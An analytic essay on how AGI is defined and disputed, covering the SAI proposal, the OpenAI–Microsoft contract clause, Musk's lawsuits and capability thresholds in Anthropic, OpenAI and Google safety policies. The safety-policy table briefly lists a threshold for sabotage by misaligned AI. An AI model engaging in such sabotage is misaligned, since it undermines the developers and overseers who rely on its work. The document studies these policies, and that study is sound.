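Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, whose quarrel with Hassabis was partly about the word "general", want a better goal for AI research. They say that a definition meant as a goal must be feasible, consistent (anything that counts as general under it must really be general) and assessable, so that researchers can measure progress. They test six well-known definitions of AGI and conclude that none meets all three criteria. Legg and Hutter's is infeasible, they argue, because no machine with finite resources could do well in every environment a computer can simulate. They find four others inconsistent because these define generality as what humans can do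 or what employers pay for.

The charge of inconsistency is only about the name. It would no longer apply if Hendrycks and his colleagues called their standard "educated-adult AI", even with the same ten domains. The worry that copying humans is too narrow a goal is a better argument.

One proposal is to replace the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure of SAI is how quickly a system learns new skills, not what it can already do.

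Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined "useful" in their definition of SAI. Bats find their way by echolocation and people can't, so somebody has to decide whether a machine with SAI must be able to learn it. The measure of speed is also incomplete. Suppose one system learns each of ten tasks in an hour, while another learns nine of them in a minute each and never learns the tenth. The second is much faster on nine of the ten tasks, but only the first could satisfy the definition. The measure also ignores prior knowledge and experience, even though a system will learn a task quickly if it has practised thousands like it. Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to theirs, takes both into account.

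SAI also seems to fail one of its proponents' own tests. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because checking it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Checking that a system can learn to beat people at *any* human task, as SAI requires, would take the same set. They could reply that a sample of tasks is enough, but then a sample would be enough for OpenAI's definition too.

These faults are serious if AGI is treated as a milestone, but much less serious if it is treated as a direction for research. A laboratory can test whether this year's system learns a fixed set of new tasks faster than last year's without knowing when it will have reached AGI.

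### The values inside the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, wanted to expose the value judgements in definitions of AGI. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence is therefore partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks without saying why, although making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is no harder to test than writing an essay. Many researchers define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, so a machine gets no credit for recognizing a bad goal. The three critics ask whether we want completely subservient machines or machines that can object. They want people to make these choices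 openly and more people to take part, but they don't offer a better definition.

People who propose redefining or abandoning the term "AGI" sometimes read too much into what a definition leaves out. An optician who tests only your eyesight isn't saying that hearing doesn't matter. But omissions from a definition of AGI can matter a great deal, because these definitions influence what companies try to build.

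A larger group went further a year later. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People who share the word think they share a goal.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that can't fail.
- Researchers treat political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- Money and luck decide which goals the field adopts.
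- Engineers who promise a "general" tool put off deciding what it is for.
- Outside experts and the communities affected get little say.

They propose that the field pursue many specific goals and let more people choose them. If it must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

That aim is even vaguer than AGI, and people who can't agree on what AGI is are unlikely to find it easier to agree on what benefits humanity. The group also says these problems exist throughout AI research, but it doesn't measure how much the term "AGI" adds to them. Researchers who stopped using the term might keep pursuing high scores on the same tests.

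The group considers the alternative of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They admit that careful work, such as DeepMind's levels, may avoid some of the traps. But they think the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that they will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. That may well be true, and researchers could test it by showing readers the same results described with and without those words.

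### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI instead of adding another. The purpose is public adjudication, which means that independent people should be able to use a definition to decide whether a particular system qualifies. The framework has five criteria:

1. **Test:** could competent people agree on whether a system had passed?
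2. **Breadth:** does the definition fix a wide range of tasks in advance, or require success at tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
3. **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system must set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
4. **Comparison:** if the system must beat humans, which humans, and at what?
5. **Stability:** will the same rule give comparable results over time?

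Each definition gets a low, partial or high grade on each criterion, but no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that verdict, who can check it or hear an appeal, and who may change the rule.

| Kind of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
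| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

"Better than humans" does worst because the person making the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans. Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim can hold if many tasks are enough, but it fails on Hendrycks's definition, which requires matching the same well-educated adult in all ten domains. Some of the evidence is now out of date. The best score cited on ARC-AGI-2 is 24 per cent, but Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the next version of the test in one set-up. Better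 systems can change whether such claims succeed, but not how well the definitions are written.

The main weakness is that one person chose the definitions, wrote the grading rules and gave the grades. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this, and says the exercise shows that the framework is coherent and plausible, but not that other people would reach the same grades. Nobody has yet tested whether they would.

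The rule needs testing because two careful readers could both follow it and still grade SAI differently on breadth. One might grade it high because a system must learn tasks it wasn't prepared for, while the other might grade it low because nobody has fixed in advance which tasks count as useful.

### Does a new meaning answer the old question?

Someone who asks whether AGI is coming may want to know whether they will keep their job. If a researcher replies that human intelligence was never general and that we should measure speed of learning, the person asking can fairly complain that this doesn't answer their question.

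P.F. Strawson made a similar complaint about Carnap in 1963. He said that offering an exact scientific concept to somebody puzzled by an everyday one would only "change the subject", like giving a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Pinder explains that, for Strawson, everyday concepts have many uses that scientific ones don't, and the puzzles come from those uses. Defining temperature, for example, doesn't settle whether an object is really warm when it feels warm to one person and cold to another.

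Whether the objection matters therefore depends on what the new concept is for. It doesn't weaken SAI as a target for engineers, but SAI is less useful for answering the worried worker. A machine with SAI could learn to outdo people at any task, so its arrival would be very relevant to that worker. But the worker could take no comfort from hearing that no machine has SAI yet, because a system without it might already do most office work and be slow to learn the rest.

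Blili-Hamelin and the larger group want researchers to ask what people need rather than whether a machine is AGI. That is a respectable aim, but it doesn't answer the worker's question or Russell's question about whether a very capable machine would be dangerous.

Herman Cappelen defends conceptual engineers against Strawson's objection that they change the subject. He argues that a word's meaning can change while the topic stays the same. For example, people who use "family" more broadly than their grandparents did can still disagree with them about families. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts this defence on one understanding of the objection, but asks what makes the topic the same and suggests that it may be the concept's function. Cappelen answers in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* that a continuous history connects the different uses,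 which needn't have any one feature in common. *The Old Problem Problem* maintains that Strawson's objection still has no fully satisfactory answer.

Even if Cappelen is right, the standard for AGI can change while the topic stays the same. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. Minsky and Brockman may have been talking about the same topic, but a system that meets today's definitions may be unable to grease a car.

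### Who could make a new meaning stick?

Even if everyone who read about SAI agreed that it was a better concept than AGI, other people might keep saying "AGI". Cappelen points out that the meaning of an English word depends partly on billions of uses over a long time, and that nobody has much control over those uses.

The history of "AGI" suggests that a few people can introduce a term but can't control how others use it. According to Ben Goertzel, quoted in a 2024 paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Shane Legg suggested the phrase in 2002 as a title for a book Goertzel was editing. Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997, and a series of conferences helped to spread it. In 2026, Goertzel found that Astra lacked a creative spark, while OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

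Reformers may not need that much control over a word's meaning. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, describe two replies to Cappelen. First, a large group can shift a word's meaning by using it in the new way for long enough. Second, a speaker often needs to convince only a small audience. For example, a football pundit can use "statistician" for a fan who never plays but knows all the numbers, and the argument works as long as listeners understand the new use.

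That would be enough for SAI, because a laboratory could adopt it without asking anyone else. Getting the field to stop aiming at AGI is harder, because conferences and funders would have to agree. Aguilera Briones needs the support of a regulator or a standards body, which at least controls its own documents.

Institutions can control concepts very effectively. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) give the example of the World Health Organization, which publishes and revises a classification of diseases so that doctors, lawyers and insurers mean the same thing. But Queloz and Bieber don't want anybody to have such power over public language in general, because whoever controlled the concepts people use to judge their rulers could manufacture consent. It is probably good that no company can decide what everyone means by "AGI" or "safe",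 since it could then claim to have kept a promise by redefining the words in it.

### One word or several?

A concept that is good for one purpose may be bad for another. Aguilera Briones distinguishes adjudication from three other uses of a definition: giving people a shared vocabulary, supporting forecasts and triggering protective action early. Some false alarms are acceptable in a rule that triggers safeguards, but not in one that transfers a billion dollars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar objection to DeepMind's levels, which were meant to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress all at once.

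A system that is extremely good at breaking into computers but slow to learn anything else would do badly on SAI, yet a safety rule ought to cover it. This is a strong reason to have several terms. However, people must then learn them all, and a company can advertise whichever one its product satisfies.

There is also a good case for keeping a vague word alongside the exact ones. Mitchell told Scientific American that "AGI" became popular among researchers who wanted to return to building broadly capable machines, because they thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess. They didn't need to agree on a threshold for AGI, because a chess program was plainly far below it.

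A vague word can also be enough to warn people in time. If forecasters say a big storm is coming, residents can board up their windows before anyone knows whether it will be category 3 or 4. Similarly, governments can prepare for machines that do most human work before anyone settles which tasks count. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who argue against AGI as a goal, accept that a disputed concept can be useful, citing the view that disagreement about "privacy" helps the concept adapt to new technology.

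Some rules need a precise threshold, such as an insurance policy that pays out only for category 4 storms. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit every definition of AGI. The term's vagueness also lets people use the same announcement to warn voters and attract investors.

### Prestige, money and concern

People who argue about AGI may really be negotiating over who gets admired, funded or feared. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term spread, described it to Scientific American as "a pejorative" because it made other researchers' work look narrow. The psychologist Alison Gopnik called it little more than "a very good marketing slogan". The article suggests that we might be slower to fear an AI apocalypse if AGI were called something like "advanced complex information processing".

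A motive alone doesn't show that a dispute is a metalinguistic negotiation. Plunkett and Sundell distinguish disputes about what a word means from disputes about what it should mean. Old papers can be evidence of whether "AGI" originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, but not of whether we should return to that meaning. Some people argue openly about what we should mean. Goldfeder and colleagues, for example, defend SAI by its effects on research.

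In other cases, the method of elimination can help, in which both sides stop using the disputed word. If they then make the same predictions but keep arguing, they aren't disagreeing about the system's abilities. Toby Walsh's offer to eat his hat is evidence of a disagreement about abilities, because it rested on a prediction about what Astra can't do.

We could test whether money affects what companies call AGI by looking at cases where the financial stakes change but the system doesn't. It is suspicious if a company lowers its bar for AGI as soon as an announcement becomes profitable. Brockman's announcement came after the term had stopped being a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it also came with a new model, so it is weak evidence. What companies say may also depend on their audience. Plunkett and Sundell note that people arguing on the radio may care more about the listeners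 than about each other. Aguilera Briones suggests that one firm could treat AGI as distant when it wants to avoid regulation and as close when it wants to raise capital. We could check this by comparing what a firm's executives tell legislators and investors in the same month.

None of this would prove that anyone was insincere, since someone who profits from a definition may still believe it is the best one. Critics have interests too, and Aguilera Briones admits that wide use of the framework would be professionally rewarding.

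Researchers could also test whether the choice of term matters. They could give several groups the same description of a system, calling it "AGI" for one group, "SAI" for another and "a computer program" for a third, then ask people how much they would trust it, whether they would invest in it and how much it worried them. If the groups gave the same answers, the dispute over the term would matter very little.

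## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in 2019, it got rights to OpenAI's technology only until that technology became AGI. Microsoft could therefore lose a great deal of money depending on what counted as AGI, yet both companies' chief executives had a low opinion of the term. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella preferred to look for 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

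### How the clause changed

Only the 2019 contract has become public, and only because of a lawsuit. Evidence about later versions comes from press reports of private documents and from short summaries the companies published.

| Date | What "AGI" meant | Who decided | What followed from AGI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Microsoft had no right to sell the system | The contract, for the definition; an OpenAI announcement, a legal complaint and press reports for the rest |
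| 2023 | Reportedly the same, plus the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | Reportedly OpenAI's board | Microsoft could lose access to new technology | Press reports |
| October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, subject to a panel of experts | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods ended | Published summary |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Joint statement |
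| April 2026 | No mention of AGI | Nobody | Apparently nothing | Published summary |

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from that announcement to its end. The contract's definition of AGI became public in 2026, when the 36-page document became an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

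The contract's definition of AGI matches the one in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, except that the charter has "systems" and the contract has "a system". The difference could have mattered if OpenAI had sold one model for legal work, another for accounting and a third for programming. Together, the models might have outperformed people at a large share of valuable work without any one of them being AGI under the contract.

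The decision belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit board, and Microsoft's terms would "only apply to pre-AGI technology", as Associated Press (2025) reported.

The 2023 version is less certain. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In its account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in all. Willison asks whether AGI now simply meant making that much money, but "only when" makes the money a requirement for AGI, not a definition of it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* likewise describes the profits as an addition to the older wording about outperforming humans. The addition could therefore only delay AGI, and a hugely profitable video app wouldn't have counted unless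 it also met the older wording.

The $100 billion in profits would probably have come too late to affect Microsoft's access. OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, and Microsoft's access ran only through 2030, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. If investors had to receive the money first, OpenAI would have had about two years to earn it. But the reported wording refers to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so the board might have relied on a forecast.

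The figure of $100 billion came from OpenAI's structure, which capped what investors could earn. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought the cap hardly restricted anyone. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court filings, she wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies".

By 2025 Microsoft reportedly wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the 2019 deal gave Microsoft an effective veto over major decisions. Microsoft withheld its approval for this reason, according to a report that The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarises. So the clause affected the companies' bargaining before OpenAI had declared anything to be AGI.

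The agreement of October 2025 kept the clause but reduced what Microsoft would lose under it. According to OpenAI's (2025) summary, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would then lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 in any case. But it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models built after AGI. Microsoft therefore risked having to share the most valuable system OpenAI would ever make, rather than losing it altogether, as it had risked under the 2019 terms.

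The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but the public hadn't seen the definition. The statement was meant to reassure people about OpenAI's new funding, which included a large contribution from Amazon. Part of Amazon's money reportedly depended on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI, so the term may have appeared in a second contract too.

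Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Unlike the earlier published terms, the announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause has ended, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger supports this inference.

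Setting an end date for the revenue share removed a risk for each company. Under the October terms, the only published event that ended the revenue share was the panel's verification of AGI. An early verdict would have cost Microsoft years of payments, and OpenAI might have gone on paying indefinitely if the panel never reached one.

### Who would have gained

If the two companies had agreed about everything a new system could do and disagreed only about whether it was AGI, their dispute would have been verbal. But it wouldn't have been *merely* verbal, because money was at stake. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. Chalmers imagined someone offering a prize for the right answer about the man and the squirrel, and Microsoft and OpenAI had set up such a prize, worth billions of dollars.

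An invented example shows how much could depend on the choice of definition. In the example, OpenAI releases a system that works without supervision and does most paid work better than the people now doing it. Rivals soon sell equally good systems, and prices fall close to the cost of running them. OpenAI takes in $60 billion a year. It pays Microsoft $12 billion, spends $46 billion on everything else, and keeps $2 billion as profit. The example assumes that AGI has the consequences set out in October 2025.

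Under the charter's wording, the system is AGI, so OpenAI stops paying Microsoft. OpenAI's profit rises to $14 billion a year, and it can sell the system through Amazon and Google as well. Microsoft loses $12 billion a year and its exclusive rights. As a shareholder that owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, it gets back only a little over $3 billion of the $12 billion.

Under the profit test, the system isn't AGI. At $2 billion a year, OpenAI would need 50 years to make $100 billion, and in the meantime Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and keep receiving payments from OpenAI. Without those payments, which were supposed to end when OpenAI reached AGI, OpenAI would need only about seven years.

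The example also shows that the profit test depends on competition as well as capability. The system is just as capable as it would be if OpenAI had no competitors, but most of the benefit goes to customers, who get excellent work done cheaply. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, yet under this test, lower prices for those benefits might leave its system further from counting as AGI.

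The profit test is defensible if the clause was meant to let early investors collect everything they had been promised before they lost access to OpenAI's technology. In that case, $100 billion is the right threshold. But the test then has very little to do with artificial general intelligence, and the contract could have referred directly to investors being paid in full.

### What could a court do with the definition?

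If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2024 and Microsoft had sued, a judge would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. Suppose a system outperforms people in jobs that account for 60 per cent of all wages but only 35 per cent of all working hours, because it is best at well-paid office work. It outperforms people at most economically valuable work if we measure work by wages, but not if we measure it by hours. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system has to beat the average worker or the best one.

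Vague wording doesn't usually make a contract void. American courts ask whether the terms are certain enough to show whether someone has broken the agreement and what the remedy should be. They are reluctant to void a contract that both sides have carried out for years. A judge would more likely have tried to work out what the two companies meant.

Judges have had to decide what more ordinary words mean in contracts. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a Swiss company had ordered chicken from New York and received old birds fit only for stewing. It said that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for frying, while the seller said that the word covered chickens of any age. Both sides knew what had been delivered. Judge Henry Friendly considered the negotiations, the usage of the poultry trade, government regulations and the price, which was too low for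 the seller to have made a profit on young birds. He ruled against the buyer because it had failed to prove that the contract used the word in the narrower sense.

A court could have treated AGI the same way. It would have looked at OpenAI and Microsoft's drafts, emails and later conduct to work out what they meant by AGI when they signed. It wouldn't have needed to find out what general intelligence really is, or even what most researchers mean by AGI. OpenAI would probably have had to prove its reading, because it would have been relying on AGI to end Microsoft's rights.

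The evidence might still not have settled what the phrase meant. People drafting a contract sometimes choose a vague phrase because they can't agree on a precise one but still want to sign. In that case, neither company may have had a view about wages and hours in 2019, and the judge would have had to choose a reading that seemed reasonable. This is a good reason to decide in advance who will apply a word like AGI.

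### Four ways to decide

The companies tried, or reportedly tried, four ways of deciding when Microsoft's rights should end. They began with OpenAI's judgment, added a financial test, then appointed experts to check OpenAI's decision, and finally used dates.

Because OpenAI's board decided whether a system counted as AGI, it could use the word to help itself. Microsoft had reason to fear that the board would declare AGI early to escape the licence. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) argued that the board had come under Microsoft's influence and would put off the finding forever, so that AGI would "always be a day away". Both fears were reasonable, because the board's decision depended on who had influence over it.

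American law generally requires a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, so the board couldn't have called a spam filter AGI to save money. But that duty wouldn't have settled whether to measure work by wages or hours. Leaving the decision to a board does have advantages, since a board can decide quickly and can consider the clause's purpose, including protection against dangers that nobody foresaw in 2019. If the other side sues, though, the dispute may take several years.

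**A financial proxy.** A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the property a rule is meant to track. Companies have a good deal of control over their profits, even though profit looks objective. OpenAI could have reached the threshold sooner by cutting research or, if a forecast was enough, by making an optimistic one. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, so it could have delayed this by undercutting OpenAI's prices.

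Courts see similar disputes when a company's buyer promises the sellers an extra payment if the business does well. In *Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq* (2015), the contract forbade the buyer to act with the intent of reducing that payment. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to read a broader duty into the contract, so the buyer could make business decisions that it knew might reduce the payment, as long as that wasn't its purpose. If a court had taken the same view here, Microsoft could have cut its prices to win customers. Delay is an even bigger problem, because profits may come many years after an ability, or never.

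Independent experts on a panel would have less reason to favour either side, but the parties would then dispute who picks them and how the contract words their question. Testing a system on "most economically valuable work" would also take time, and the system might be out of date before the panel finished. Worse, the panel in the October 2025 terms could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but did not address Musk's worry, because OpenAI could prevent a verdict by not declaring AGI.

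Courts seldom reopen an expert's answer if the parties agreed to accept it. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, the English Court of Appeal let an accountancy firm's figure for a company's sales stand because the accountants had done what the contract required. But Delaware's Court of Chancery explained in *Penton Business Media v. Informa* (2018) that an expert normally has authority only over particular factual questions, while an arbitrator can decide a whole legal dispute. AI researchers and economists could say how well a system does each kind of work. Whether "most" refers to wages or hours is a question about the contract, and a court might well have decided that itself. A panel therefore needs either a definition that leaves it only questions of fact or clear authority to settle the meaning too.

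If a licence ends on a fixed date, such as 2030, nobody can argue about whether that date has arrived. A company could manipulate only the timing, by holding back its best model until the licence had run out. But a date has no connection with what a system can do. If OpenAI builds a system far beyond human ability in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it, as it would to any other product.

A fixed date is acceptable for the revenue share, because a company can stop sharing its revenue in 2030 as sensibly as on the day it builds AGI. But the original clause was also meant to keep the most powerful system out of an ordinary commercial licence, which a date cannot do. The companies settled their argument about the word "AGI" largely by giving up that protection.

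### Musk's lawsuits

In February 2024 Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, filed a complaint in a California state court asking for a ruling that the language model GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling for Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing, and for OpenAI's next generation of models.

Musk relied partly on a paper by Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. This was poor evidence, since an incomplete version of AGI is not yet AGI. GPT-4 also fell well short of doing most valuable work autonomously and better than people. A judge could have refused the request without deciding exactly where AGI begins, or might have declined to interpret the licence at all, because Musk wasn't a party to it.

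Musk dropped the suit in June 2024, before any judge reached that question, and brought a different one in federal court that August. The new suit came to trial in Oakland on the same day that Microsoft announced the April amendment. By then, Musk was accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them.

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The dismissed claims included the one against Microsoft.

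Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury didn't rule on the merits. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has filed. The judge thought there was substantial evidence that he had missed the deadline for suing, and an appeal on that point wouldn't require anyone to define AGI. Even if Musk had won at trial, the meaning of AGI might have remained open, because the jury could have decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity without deciding whether GPT-4 was generally intelligent.

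## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

In its 2018 charter, a year before it signed its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI made a promise that depended on the word "AGI". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

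This promise was generous but very hard to apply. OpenAI would have had to decide what counts as "most economically valuable work", as a judge might have had to under the Microsoft contract, and then estimate a rival's chance of building a system that does it. Shane Legg's estimate of a 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028 doesn't meet the condition, because he was using a different definition and estimating the chance that *anybody* would succeed. If three companies each had an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 per cent, but OpenAI wouldn't have to help any of them. Even if one rival were the clear favourite, OpenAI could decide that the rival wasn't "value-aligned".

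In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise, according to Euronews (2026). The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise applies.

### Abilities instead of intelligence

The safety policies that AI companies have written since then mostly avoid the words "intelligent" and "AGI". They rely on capability thresholds, which are dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. The main examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

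| Policy | Thresholds | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four: non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain, and stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
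| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Critical capability levels", with "tracked" levels in some areas | Google | Plans to reduce severe risks |

Companies can apply these thresholds without a theory of intelligence. A model could reach the biological weapons threshold and still be unable to run a shop, and a company could restrict the model without deciding whether it understands biology. But the thresholds also contain vague words.

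### When does a model help "significantly"?

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this threshold, as it explained in "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5". "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the best-known experiment on novices, a randomised trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right, because those models were more than a year older than Opus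 5.5.

The trial does show that "significant" has two meanings. Statisticians call a difference significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large, while people who worry about weapons call help significant if it makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely. Suppose that half of the 153 novices had help from a model, and that it doubled their success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. About eight of them would have succeeded instead of four. Chance often produces a difference that small, so it would probably not have been statistically significant. Yet almost anyone would call a model's help significant if it doubled the number of people who could make a dangerous weapon.

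Two reviewers could also agree that a model raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent but disagree about whether it helps "significantly". Without using that word, they could still disagree about how much extra risk a company may impose on other people. This disagreement is about values, so a bigger trial wouldn't resolve it.

Anthropic didn't need to resolve such a disagreement to act cautiously. The lower threshold requires protections that Anthropic already had, including software that blocks dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass it, and security against theft of the model. Treating one more model as dangerous therefore added relatively little burden.

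### What counts as a "novel" weapon?

The higher threshold is for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now stands in the way of developing novel weapons. Anthropic explains what it means in some detail:

- The weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.
- The people using the model are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities.
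- With the model's help, they could do everything from designing the agent to spreading it.
- Without the model, they would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people.
- "Without the model" means in a world with, for instance, only the best AI of 2023.

The fixed date in the last condition is valuable. If Anthropic compared each model only with the previous one, each might seem to add little, even if together they had replaced the specialist entirely.

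Under the policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the evidence, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. The policy doesn't name a test that a model must pass or fail.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2", but doubted that tests for it would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt was about the evidence rather than the meaning of "novel", since he and Anthropic reached the same verdict.

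It is reasonable to doubt whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because nobody can responsibly test this by asking a team to build a weapon with it. Testers have to examine separate skills and infer the rest. Suppose a project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete all ten about 11 per cent of the time. If its reliability at each step rises to 95 per cent, that figure rises to about 60 per cent. A moderate improvement on the tests could therefore mean a large change in what a team using the model can do.

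People could still argue about the word "novel". If a model helped a team make a small change to a known pathogen, one reviewer might call the result novel because it had never existed before, while another might say that only a new design counts. Anthropic's explanation helps because the reviewers can instead ask whether the team would otherwise have needed one of those few hundred specialists, which is a factual question, although a hard one to answer.

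The answer has fewer consequences than one might expect. When a model reaches the higher threshold, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers about them. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger protection that would withstand even well-funded attackers, but says it can't commit to doing so alone. The first version of the policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

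### How fast is "dramatic" acceleration?

Companies also have thresholds for AI that does AI research, because such systems could help build better ones, which could speed up research further. Anthropic says its threshold is reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably comes from automating research.

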